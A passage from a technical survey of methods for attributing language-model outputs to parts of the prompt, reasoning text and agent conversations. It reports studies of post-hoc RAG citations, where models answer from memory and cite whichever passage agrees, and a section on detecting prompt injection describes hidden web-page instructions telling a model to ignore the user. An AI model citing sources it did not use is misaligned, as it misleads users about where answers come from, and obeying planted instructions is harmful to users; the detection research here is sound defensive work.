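| Weights of an unweighted linear fit | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Interaction | −0.8 | +0.8 |

In the "or" case, the sentence added first gets the full credit of 0.8, and in the "and" case, the sentence added second does. Each sentence comes first in one of the two orders, so each averages 0.4 in both cases. The Shapley values correctly show that both sentences matter, which leave-one-out misses in the "or" case. But they don't show what would happen if one of the sentences were missing.

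A linear fit to all four probabilities has the same problem. Each sentence's weight is the average probability with it minus the average without it, which is 0.4 in both cases (0.9 − 0.5 for "or" and 0.5 − 0.1 for "and"). ContextCite fits logits instead, which changes each weight to about 2.2 before the lasso shrinks it, but the two cases still have the same weights.

The line fits poorly. In the "or" case, it predicts 0.3 with neither sentence, 0.7 with one and 1.1 with both, so it is off by 0.2 every time. The errors are the same size in the "and" case. Yet the linear datamodeling score over these four prompts is 0.82 in both cases, because the line still gets the order mostly right. A good score is therefore compatible with either kind of logic. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend holding out a few deletions to check the surrogate. Comparing predicted and actual values, as well as their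 order, would make this check more informative.

The interaction in the last row of the table does separate the two cases. It is the effect of the two sentences together beyond the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = p(both) − p(only A) − p(only B) + p(neither)

A negative interaction means that the sentences partly substitute for each other, and a positive one means that they help each other. The size of the interaction depends on the scale. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.01 with neither sentence, and each sentence multiplies the odds by 30. The probability is then 0.23 with one sentence and 0.90 with both, which is an interaction of +0.45. On the logit scale the interaction is zero, because each sentence adds the same amount to the logit whether or not the other is present. One should therefore check the scale before taking a positive interaction to mean that the answer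 depends on having both sentences.

### Many copies of the same fact

With more than two parts, Shapley values and linear fits no longer agree. If ten sentences all give the launch date and any one of them is enough, each has a Shapley value of 0.08, a tenth of the total. In an unweighted linear fit, each sentence's weight is its average effect over every combination of the other nine. It has an effect only when all nine are missing, which is one combination in 512, so its weight is about 0.0016. With 32 random deletions, ContextCite would probably never remove all ten sentences at once, so it would score them all as unimportant. Its developers expected this failure.

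The methods differ in how much of the rest of the prompt is present when they measure a part's effect. Leave-one-out always keeps all of it, while ContextCite keeps about half. With 98 sentences, its coin tosses keep between 39 and 59 of them more than 95% of the time. Shapley values give equal weight to every possible number of other parts, from none to all.

In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue that repeating a fact shouldn't increase its importance. They compare a prompt to the directions a traveller gets from three people. The first says to turn left, the second repeats this and the third disagrees. In the researchers' view, the first person should get most of the credit for the left turn. Their score, RISE, measures the information a part of the prompt adds about the output beyond what the rest of the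 prompt provides. But they also prove that two exact copies both score zero, so neither the first person nor the second would get any credit. RISE avoids counting repeated advice several times but, like leave-one-out, it fails to identify the advice that the traveller followed.

Exact Shapley values require the response's probability for every subset of the parts, and 20 parts have more than a million subsets. Kernel SHAP, a common approximation, fits a linear surrogate to a sample of subsets and gives more weight to those that are nearly full or nearly empty. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite's unweighted fit picked more important sentences than Kernel SHAP did, especially with few deletions.

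Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) later got a different result in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, which compared SHAP and ContextCite with their own method, CAMAB. CAMAB uses the results so far to choose which sentences to delete next. After each run, it updates its estimate of every sentence's weight and how uncertain that estimate is. It then draws a plausible set of weights at random and keeps the sentences whose weights are positive. With 40 runs per question on HotpotQA and Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the top-ranked sentence lowered the response's log-probability by 0.521 for CAMAB, 0.475 for SHAP and 0.429 for ContextCite. On news summaries, the drops were 0.400 for CAMAB, 0.398 for SHAP and 0.358 for ContextCite.

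The comparison wasn't quite even, because CAMAB and SHAP fitted average log-probabilities per token while ContextCite fitted logits. The ranking also depends on the number of runs. When Pan and colleagues allowed only 20 runs on HotpotQA and compared the new responses with the old ones, ContextCite's top sentence mattered more than SHAP's, which agrees with the 2024 result. CAMAB's scores are still weights to add up, so they can't be used to distinguish "or" from "and" either.

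### Searching for a set of tokens

Another approach looks for the tokens that matter most as a group. For the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient", leave-one-out gives low scores to "doctor" and "patient", because a model can guess either word from the other, and gives the highest score to "his". *JoPA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for a chosen number k of tokens whose joint removal most lowers the probability of the response.

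JoPA first computes the gradient once and masks the k tokens with the largest gradients. It then picks one masked and one unmasked token at random, favouring those with large gradients, and swaps them. It keeps the swap if the response becomes less probable and undoes it otherwise. After a fixed number of attempts, the tokens still masked are the explanation. The search can miss the best set, but the number of model runs doesn't depend on the length of the prompt.

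*XPrompt* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports tests that mask three tokens per prompt, on about 110 prompts from each of three datasets. The table shows the probability LLaMA-2 7B assigns to the response after masking, as a share of the original probability, so lower values are better.

| Dataset | Random tokens | One-at-a-time scores | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 0.842 | 0.602 | 0.549 |
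| News | 0.944 | 0.910 | 0.604 |
| Counselling conversations | 0.958 | 0.760 | 0.710 |

The difference was large only for the news prompts. With another model, Vicuna 7B, it was small on all three datasets. The joint search directly minimises the quantity in the table, so it would be expected to do well there. The researchers therefore also had the models write new responses to the masked prompts, and these differed most from the originals when the joint search had chosen what to mask.

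The search took about 15 seconds per prompt, compared with 1,170 to 1,807 seconds for scoring tokens one at a time. Most of that gap exists because the researchers generated text again for every token when they ran the one-at-a-time method. Leave-one-out with a fixed response is much faster.

A set of tokens is more informative than separate scores when words can replace each other, but it doesn't show how the tokens combine. In the rocket example, a search with k = 2 would return the same two sentences in the "or" case and the "and" case, with a drop of 0.8 each time. One would have to delete each sentence separately to tell the cases apart.

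### Adding interactions to the surrogate

A surrogate can include terms for pairs, triples and larger groups of prompt parts as well as for single parts. With a term for every group, it can reproduce any pattern of responses exactly, but it has as many terms as there are subsets of parts. A practical method has to find the few groups that matter without testing every group.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, write the surrogate as a sum in which each term belongs to a group of parts. A term counts positively if an even number of its parts are missing and negatively if an odd number are. For the rocket example the coefficients are:

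| | Constant | First sentence | Second sentence | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Both are necessary | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.2 |

With both sentences missing in the "or" case, for instance, the sum is 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is correct. The coefficients for single sentences are the same in both cases, and the pair's coefficient has the same sign as the interaction.

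SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large. It chooses its deletions so that the results can be combined into sums of many coefficients. If the assumption holds, most of these sums contain at most one large coefficient. To identify a large coefficient's group, SPEX repeats the measurements with shifted deletions. Each shift either flips the coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on the parts in the group, so the sequence of signs identifies the group. Kang and colleagues chose the shifts from an error-correcting code, so the group can still be identified when a few signs are wrong.

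SPEX can handle about 1,000 parts, while earlier interaction methods could handle about 20. Its surrogates reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% more accurately than surrogates without interactions. For one HotpotQA question with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

A variation on the trolley problem shows what interactions can add to scores for single words. The trolley is heading away from five people, and pulling the lever might strain the reader's muscles. GPT-4o mini wrongly judged the statement "You should not pull the lever" to be false 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model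 had overfitted to the original puzzle, in which pulling the lever saves lives. The interaction fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Telling the same story about a runaway cart and a brake, for example, could test it.

The main drawback of SPEX is the number of runs it needs, about 20,000 for 100 parts. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this by a factor of about ten in *ProxySPEX*, after noticing that large interactions usually come with smaller ones. If the words A, B and C had a strong joint effect, then so did most of the pairs AB, AC and BC. In two tasks, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one part from an important group were also important.

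Decision trees suit this structure. A tree might split first on whether A is present and then, only if it is, on whether B is, so it builds combinations on top of single effects. ProxySPEX fits a series of small trees to the results of random deletions and reads the interactions off them. About 200 terms were enough to describe a model's behaviour on a given input. As the researchers added more deletions, the lasso without interactions eventually stopped improving, while ProxySPEX kept getting better. One of the datasets was HotpotQA, with sentences as the parts, so ContextCite's linear formula misses some interactions even on a task where it ranks sentences well.

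Some researchers write the logic out explicitly. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses "and" terms, which count only if all of their words are present. In "He is a green hand", the pair "green" and "hand" pushes the model towards the meaning "beginner", which neither word has by itself. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) adds "or" terms, which count if at least one of their words is present. In one prompt, the presence of "fly" or "airspace" lowered the model's score for the next word "rules" by 0.53. With both kinds of term, each version of the rocket example needs a constant of 0.1 and a single term of 0.8, an "or" term in one version and an "and" term in the other. Without "or" terms, the "or" version needs three terms besides the constant: 0.8 for each sentence and −0.8 for the pair. The two descriptions give identical predictions,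 so the choice between them is a matter of simplicity.

Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, use a kernel surrogate, which predicts the result for a new subset from the results for similar subsets, without listing interactions. Two subsets are more similar when they differ in fewer parts. The paper is mainly about which training tasks affect a model, but it also applies the method to exemplars in a prompt, where prediction error was 0.4, compared with 0.8 for a linear surrogate. To evaluate their attribution scores, they treated leave-one-out scores as the correct answer. That is a strange standard for a method meant to capture interactions, because leave-one-out gives zero to both sentences in the "or" case.

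Like scores for single parts, these surrogates describe how outputs depend on inputs, not the steps in between. Butler and colleagues see ProxySPEX as a way to find which combinations of inputs matter before further research into how the model computes with them.

### What the scores cannot tell

In the rocket example, a Shapley value of 0.4 could accompany a leave-one-out effect of either 0 or 0.8. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result of this kind for any attribution method that is complete and linear.

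An attribution method is complete if the scores of all the inputs add up to the model's output minus its average output on some baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, every input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. People often choose Shapley values and integrated gradients because they have both properties.

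If a model f has a single numerical input x, with an actual value of 1 and a baseline value of 0, completeness requires the score of x to be f(1) − f(0). The functions f(x) = x² − x, f(x) = x − x² and f(x) = 0 therefore all give x a score of zero. But as x increases slightly from 1, the output of the first rises, that of the second falls, and that of the third doesn't change. The score compares the actual input with a distant baseline, so it doesn't show how the output changes near the actual input.

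Bilodeau and colleagues showed that the same trick works for any input, any score and any two kinds of local behaviour, as long as the model could be a sufficiently flexible function, which ordinary neural networks are. If someone uses a score to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with an input, the share of right answers that their rule can guarantee for rising models and the share it can guarantee for falling ones add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin gives the same total. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that increasing the input would increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to the input.

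Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem covers the worst case, and the methods might work better on real networks. The researchers therefore trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and tried to use the scores to predict how changing one input would affect the output. Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME, which depend only on the network's outputs near the actual input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the image datasets.

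There are ways around the result. If the model is known to be linear, the scores describe it correctly. If only extremely small changes matter, the plain gradient is enough. Otherwise, one can test the model directly by changing the input many times and observing the output. In one example, the question is whether a 5% change in any of ten inputs could move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

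For prompts, the theorem applies most directly to integrated gradients, which use the tokens' embeddings. Bilodeau and colleagues proved it for continuous inputs and say the same proof works for inputs that take more than a few distinct values, but a sentence that is either present or absent takes only two. The theorem also doesn't cover ContextCite, whose scores don't have to add up to the total effect. In the example with ten copies of the date, the weights of the full linear fit add up to only 0.016, out of a total effect of 0.8.

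But the practical advice still applies, and deletions make it easy to follow. Checking whether the answer would stay the same without a particular sentence takes one run with that sentence deleted. Checking whether the answer needs both of two sentences ("and") or just one of them ("or") takes four runs. Scores are most useful for choosing which of the many possible deletions to try.

### Checking answers, shortening prompts and finding planted instructions

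Many uses of attribution need only reliable facts about inputs and outputs. For example, if removing a malicious sentence stops the model from obeying it, the removal works no matter how many attention heads the model used to follow the sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried ContextCite on three such tasks.

The first was checking answers. They used ContextCite to find the sentences that had most influenced an answer, showed the model only those sentences, and asked whether they supported the answer. They took the model's probability for "yes" as a measure of confidence. On 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of Google searches with Wikipedia articles, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than asking the same question with the whole text. The attribution took 256 deletions per answer. The check combines contributive and corroborative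 attribution. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that attribution methods fail when the prompt overlaps with what the model learned in training, so the check is less dependable when the model already knew the answer.

The same sentences can improve the answer. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy rose when it answered again from only the 2 to 16 most influential sentences on HotpotQA, or the 8 to 128 most influential on Natural Questions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that a model can find the right sentences and still answer wrongly, because distracting text around them leads it to misread them. Shortening the prompt helps with this kind of mistake, but not when the model relied on the wrong sentences.

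The third use was finding planted instructions. A web page might contain a hidden sentence telling any language model that reads it to ignore the user's question and say something else. In prompts where such an attack had succeeded, ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time. That figure pools three small tests:

| Attack | Model | Successful attacks tested | Planted text ranked first |
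|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions written by hand | Phi-3-mini | 20 | 90% |
| Characters optimised to make the model refuse | Phi-3-mini | 22 | 85% |
| Optimised text around an instruction | Llama-3-8B | 91 | 99% |

Most of the cases come from the last attack, where ContextCite did best. In one of its misses, the optimised characters were supposed to stop Phi-3-mini from summarising an article about the town of Tupper Lake, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a man who had set himself on fire in protest against the Vietnam War. The model refused to summarise the article even without the planted characters, so the attribution was probably right, although the test counted it as an error.

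Long prompts make the search harder because a planted sentence may be one of thousands. Wang, Zou and colleagues designed TracLLM (2025) for such prompts. It divides the text into groups, scores them, discards those with low scores and splits each remaining group in two, repeating these steps until only single passages remain. It can score the groups with leave-one-out, Shapley values or other methods, and can combine their results. The choice of method matters if an attacker plants the same instruction in several documents, because leave-one-out would then give every copy a score near zero.

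## Tracing influence through the model's own reasoning text

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each new token then depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far, so a fact in the prompt can reach the answer by way of the reasoning. In this invented example, p1 and p2 are parts of the prompt, and g1 and g2 are sentences the model generates:

```
p1: Mia buys three boxes of 12 pencils.
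p2: She gives away 6. How many pencils does she have left?
g1: Mia buys 3 × 12 = 36 pencils.
g2: 36 − 6 = 30, so she has 30 left.
```

Suppose a program deletes p1, leaves g1 in place and measures the probability of g2 again. The probability barely changes, because g1 still contains the 36. Leave-one-out therefore gives p1 a score near zero, although the model is unlikely to have reached 30 without it. The same thing happens when two sentences of a prompt give the same date, except that here the model wrote the second copy itself.

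One way around this is to score the whole response instead of only the answer. Deleting p1 makes g1 much less probable, so p1 gets a high score. But a prompt sentence that only affected a digression in the reasoning also gets credit. Another way is to delete p1 and have the model reason again from scratch. This captures the full effect on the answer, but every deletion requires a long generation, and the new reasoning may differ from the old by chance.

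In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that attribution scores have no definite meaning until the analyst specifies which text can receive credit and what is held constant. For example, when a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help predict "noir", but its meaning comes from "black". Nguyen used integrated gradients to measure attribution in OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, as it gave short answers to 120 questions. On average, the text the model had already generated received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%, with the rest going to the system prompt and formatting tokens. When only the prompt could receive credit, about half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens changed. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding that the prompt hardly mattered because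 generated text received a high share of the attribution.

### Adding up the paths

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE that follows influence through the generated text. It starts by scoring every generated token or sentence against everything before it, including earlier generated text. Any method for scoring single parts will do. CAGE then sets negative scores to zero and divides the scores for each generated sentence by their sum. If Tᵢⱼ is the score of part j for sentence i, the result is

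Aᵢⱼ = max(Tᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(Tᵢₖ, 0)

Suppose that deleting p1 lowers the log-probability of g1 by 1.8 nats and deleting p2 lowers it by 0.2. For g2, the drops are 2.4 nats for g1, 0.6 for p2 and zero for p1. Dividing by the sums gives these shares:

| | p1 | p2 | g1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 draws on | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| g2 draws on | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Direct scoring uses only the prompt columns of the last row, so p1 gets nothing. CAGE multiplies the shares along each path from the answer back to the prompt and adds up the paths. The only path to p1 goes through g1 and contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. p2 has two paths, a direct one worth 0.2 and one through g1 worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, for a total of 0.28.

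For longer texts, a program puts the shares into a matrix A with a row and a column for every part of the prompt and every generated sentence. A contains the direct influences, A² the paths with one stop on the way, A³ those with two, and so on. The total is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The series always comes to an end because text can only depend on earlier text. In the pencil example, A³ is already zero.

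The score of a prompt part can also be read as the probability that a random walk ends there. The walk starts at the answer and repeatedly jumps back to an earlier part, chosen at random according to the shares, until it lands in the prompt.

### Credit that has to go somewhere

Because these jumps always end in the prompt, the prompt's scores for a generated sentence always add up to 1, however little the model relied on the prompt. Suppose the model recalls in its reasoning that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species*, and deleting one prompt sentence lowers the log-probability of that step by only 0.02 nats, while deleting another lowers it by 0.01. CAGE gives the two sentences two thirds and one third of the credit, just as it would if the drops had been 2 nats and 1 nat. You therefore can't tell from its scores that the answer came from the model's weights. The scores before normalisation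 would at least be a clue, because they would all be small.

Setting negative scores to zero loses information too. If a sentence in the prompt made the answer less probable, CAGE treats it like a sentence that made no difference. Someone checking why a model ignored a warning would want to tell the two kinds of sentence apart.

Multiplying shares can also credit the wrong sentence. If g1 read "On Tuesday, Mia buys 36 pencils" and a third prompt sentence had supplied the day, part of g1's credit would pass to that sentence, although the answer uses only the number. Scoring single tokens instead of sentences reduces the problem but requires much more computation.

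Errors in the original scores also carry over. If the model writes 36 in two places, leave-one-out gives both a score near zero, and normalisation then divides the credit according to whatever small differences remain.

Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as a "structured abstraction" of how influence passes through generated text, not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation. They keep the two restrictions because, when they propagated raw scores through many steps, negative scores flipped the signs of later ones and some totals became so large that they swamped the rest.

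### How well CAGE did

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They combined it with five methods of scoring single parts and compared each combination with direct scoring by the same method. They used three datasets. In Facts, the model had to repeat three of nine facts. Math contained word problems with the filler "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. MorehopQA questions required combining facts from a long text and then reasoning about them.

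The paper's headline gains in attribution coverage, 40% on average and 134% at most, come from Math alone. Coverage is the proportion of needed sentences that receive 0.5 to 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. Gains ranged from 5% to 134% with scores from deleting or replacing text, while results with the two gradient-based methods ranged from a 6% loss to a 20% gain.

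A serious flaw in this measure is that a useless explanation can get perfect coverage. In one of the paper's examples, needed sentences alternate with fillers. If such a prompt has three needed sentences and two fillers, an explanation that scores all five equally gives each needed sentence 20%. That is within the accepted range of 17% to 50%, so coverage is perfect.

The deletion test is better evidence. The researchers replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text markers, starting with the highest-scoring one, and tracked how quickly the probability of the output fell. The probability fell faster with CAGE's ranking than with direct scoring's in all 120 comparisons. The area under the probability curve, which is smaller when the probability falls early, was 11% smaller on average for MorehopQA and Facts and 16% smaller for Math. These tests support CAGE's ranking of prompt sentences, but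 they don't check whether the influence passed through the steps in between.

The results for normalisation are mixed. On 100 MorehopQA questions with Qwen 3 8B, the full method with deletion scores had an area of 0.186, where lower is better. The area rose to 0.212 without normalisation, and to 0.214 when negative scores were kept as well. With scores that combine attention and gradients, the method did slightly better without normalisation, at 0.346 compared with 0.351.

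### Keeping the sign, and mapping every step

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps negative scores. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a version with the chosen tokens replaced by end-of-text markers, using the same response both times. It then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the tokens by working backwards through the network.

DeltaTrace avoids the saturation problem of ordinary gradients by using the slope of the straight line between the values from the two runs. When two quantities in a product change together, such as an attention weight and the information it weights, the method splits their joint effect equally between them. The scores add up to the measured difference. A negative score means the token counted against the response.

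In a deletion test on Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best results of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. Another of the methods was FlashTrace, from *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026), which traces importance back through the reasoning and becomes more faithful with even one such step. On maths problems, the area under the curve (lower is better) was 0.232 for DeltaTrace and 0.349 for FlashTrace. FlashTrace did better on questions that required eight separate items from a long text, with 0.352 to DeltaTrace's 0.429.

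In these tests, DeltaTrace explained the reasoning and the answer together, so it would credit p1 for making the 36 probable even if the answer didn't use the 36. CAGE accounts for which steps the answer drew on, but loses the sign and size of the effect.

A third method, AttriCoT, measures how each step depends on every earlier one. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) delete each prompt sentence and each reasoning step in turn. One run over the remaining text measures a deletion's effect on all later steps, so a 10-sentence prompt and a 40-step response need only 51 runs to cover all 1,180 pairs of an earlier part and a later step. A linear model then turns the measurements into scores. In 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, removing the earlier parts that AttriCoT ranked highest reduced the probability of later steps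 more than removing those ranked highest by the closest competing method.

The scores also show that the models relied heavily on the prompt for the first steps, less as the reasoning went on, and then more again somewhere between the middle and four fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models had reached an answer by then and were checking it against the question, but they haven't tested this yet. Their default method deletes one part at a time, so it can miss facts that the reasoning repeats.

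### Conversations with tools

The same problem gets worse when a model works as an agent, calling tools and talking to a user over many turns. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes a customer-service conversation in which an airline's agent promises in turn 28 that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The promise goes back to turn 24, where the agent decided that the customer was eligible. It based this on the health reason the customer gave in turn 23 and an insurance record in turn 9, which it had looked up with the user ID from turn 3. Scoring turn 28 directly against the conversation gives the highest score to turn 27, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance.

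Tokengeist works backwards from the statement to be explained. It scores every earlier sentence, gives each turn the score of its best sentence and keeps the top three turns. What happens next depends on the type of turn:

- At a user or system message, the trace stops.
- At a tool result, it follows a fixed link to the turn in which the agent called the tool.
- At any other agent turn, it scores that whole turn against everything before it and continues from there.

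Finally, it removes every link whose score is below 85% of the highest score from the same turn. Unlike CAGE, Tokengeist produces a chain of turns and doesn't divide the credit. But with attention-based scores and the default settings, it always keeps at least one earlier turn, so it can't report that the agent made something up either.

To test this, Tang and colleagues built reference chains from 685 conversations in two collections, ConFETTI and TauBench. GPT-5.4 chose statements to explain, and four GPT models independently wrote a chain for each. Automatic checks found errors such as inexact quotations in 19% of GPT-5.4's first chains, and three of the researchers judged 95 of a sample of 100 chains to be correct or nearly so. Most of the 3,970 chains in the final set were selected by majority vote, which counted a chain as confirmed if another model had named exactly the same turns.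 One researcher settled 52 difficult cases without knowing which model had written each chain.

The table shows average results for four open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using plain averaged attention as the score. The F1 score for links combines the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of reference links that the method found. Sources are the turns where a reference chain begins.

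| | One pass | One pass plus tool links | Full recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links, ConFETTI (F1) | 38.4 | 56.7 | 70.3 |
| Links, TauBench (F1) | 18.8 | 30.4 | 52.5 |
| Sources found, ConFETTI (%) | 33.7 | 52.0 | 91.9 |
| Sources found, TauBench (%) | 15.4 | 16.2 | 86.9 |

For individual models, recursion raised the share of sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%. The tool links (middle column) are a hand-written rule that any method could use. They account for more than half of the improvement in links on ConFETTI and about a third on TauBench, where the chains are longer, but almost none of the improvement in finding TauBench's sources. Recursion also helped when ContextCite supplied the scores, so the gain doesn't depend on attention.

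These results measure agreement with chains that other models wrote after reading the conversation. Tang and colleagues say the results don't measure agreement with the model's internal causal graph. The reference chains are closer to corroborative than contributive attribution. One control supports this interpretation. It scored turns only by how similar their meaning was to the statement's, without using the model, and with recursion it found 76.5% of the sources on TauBench, although most of its links were wrong.

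GPT-4.1 had written the agent's turns in TauBench and the four smaller models only read them, so the attention scores may not reflect how a model attends when it writes the turns itself. The researchers therefore had two of the smaller models rewrite conversations. Recursion helped about as much as before, but the researchers could use only cases where the model had reproduced every step of the chain, and these chains were shorter than average.

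Among the attention-based scores, Tokengeist did worst with AttnTrace, a method that repeatedly computes attention on random samples of the text. On TauBench, its F1 score for links was about 20 for two of the models and 9 for a third. Tokengeist's F1 score was lower for statements with several independent sources (52) than for simple chains (70). Even when Tokengeist found the right turn, it often missed the right words in it. With averaged attention, the overlap with the reference passages was 47 on ConFETTI and 36 on TauBench.

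The method also rarely found evidence that the agent should have followed but didn't. In one conversation, a user asked to cancel a flight and a hotel, then said "not the flight", and the agent cancelled the flight anyway. The reference chain for the agent's statement leads to the first request, the source of the mistake. For such mistaken statements, recursion with averaged attention raised the F1 score for finding the source of the error from 0.16 to 0.66, but the score for finding the correct evidence stayed below 0.3. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't mark the user's correction as evidence against what the agent said.

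## When the model already knows what the prompt says

If a prompt states that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species*, deleting that sentence may barely lower the probability of the answer "Darwin", because the model learned the fact in training. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.97, the sentence's leave-one-out score is only 0.02 nats, and an unrelated sentence might score the same.

A model's in-weight knowledge is what it learned in training and can use without finding it in the prompt. This can be a fact or a habit, such as a preference for doubling letters in an ambiguous puzzle. When a sentence in the prompt repeats this knowledge, the weights act like a second copy of the sentence. A program can delete both copies of a launch date that appears twice in a prompt, but it can't delete a copy in the weights. Shapley values and interaction terms have the same limitation, since they also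 only compare prompts with different parts missing. A score near zero can therefore mean either that a sentence is irrelevant or that the model would have known its content anyway.

### Two meanings of "contributed"

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* distinguishes two senses in which a sentence can contribute to an answer. The text may have made the answer more probable, or the answer may rest on the knowledge in the sentence, whether the model took it from the prompt or from its weights. In the Darwin example, the answer required the knowledge even though including the sentence in the prompt had almost no effect.

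ContextCite measures the text's effect on the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention that a sentence supporting an answer can get a low score, which they call unintuitive behaviour, not an error. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that a citation is faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. A model that knows the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite whichever document agrees. The citation would be correct, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know where the answer came from. If someone later corrected an error in the document, the model's answer might not change.

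Such citations do occur. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) took four words from a sentence the model had written, added them to a passage it hadn't cited, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article about him. When the four words were added to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. On three datasets based on Wikipedia, 9 to 15% of the citations switched to the altered passage. Wallat and colleagues had reported up to 57%, but with a different, much larger model.

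The argument for the other reading is based on how people use the scores. Suppose documentation says that the command df.append() works in version 1 of pandas, a software library for handling tables. If the model already knows this, the sentence scores near zero, and a program that discards low-scoring text would remove the evidence a reader needs to check the answer. Scores that depend on the model's memory are also hard to compare across models, because the same sentence could support the same answer from two models but score high with one and low with the other.

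Checking an answer doesn't require contributive attribution, though, because corroborative attribution would find the pandas sentence whatever the model already knew. The knowledge reading is more useful for finding which facts an answer depends on, wherever the model stores them. One way to estimate this dependence is to score the passages with a model that hasn't learned them.

### Teaching a model half of the passages

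*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* compares scores for the same passages before and after a model had learned some of them. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, continuing their training on a collection of cybersecurity texts. When the models answered multiple-choice questions without any passages, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B.

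Each of the 1,987 questions came with six passages, three from the training collection and three from a second collection that the researchers had kept out of fine-tuning. For each collection, a search program found ten candidates and GPT-4o selected the three most relevant. GPT-4o then joined the six passages in random order into one document, with a marker showing where each began.

The researchers tested AttriBoT, ContextCite, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the response with those of the prompt, and uses Shapley values to divide the credit among the most similar prompt tokens.

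Two of their measures use the accuracy A of the original model, before fine-tuning, with different passages in the prompt:

sufficiency = (A(top k only) − A(none)) / (A(all) − A(none))

necessity = (A(all) − A(all except top k)) / (A(all) − A(none))

Suppose accuracy is 40% with no passages and 60% with all six. If the three top-ranked passages alone give 55%, their sufficiency is 0.75, because they provide 15 of the 20 points gained. If removing those three lowers accuracy from 60% to 50%, their necessity is 0.5, because 10 of the 20 points are lost.

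A third measure compares a method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning. If O₁ is 1 when both rankings have the same passage at the top and 0 otherwise, O₂ is the share of passages that their top twos have in common, and so on, then

agreement = ½O₁ + ¼O₂ + ⅛O₃ + …

Identical rankings score 1. Two random rankings of six passages would score 0.31 to 0.33 on average, depending on whether the sum stops at six.

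| | Agreement, Llama 3 8B | Agreement, Qwen3 8B | Agreement, Qwen3 32B | Sufficiency of top three, Qwen3 32B | Necessity of top three, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

The rankings changed a great deal, and for AttriBoT and TracLLM on the two smaller models, agreement was barely better than for random rankings. TracLLM usually picked the most useful passages, with the best combination of sufficiency and necessity in seven of nine settings, but its rankings were among the least stable.

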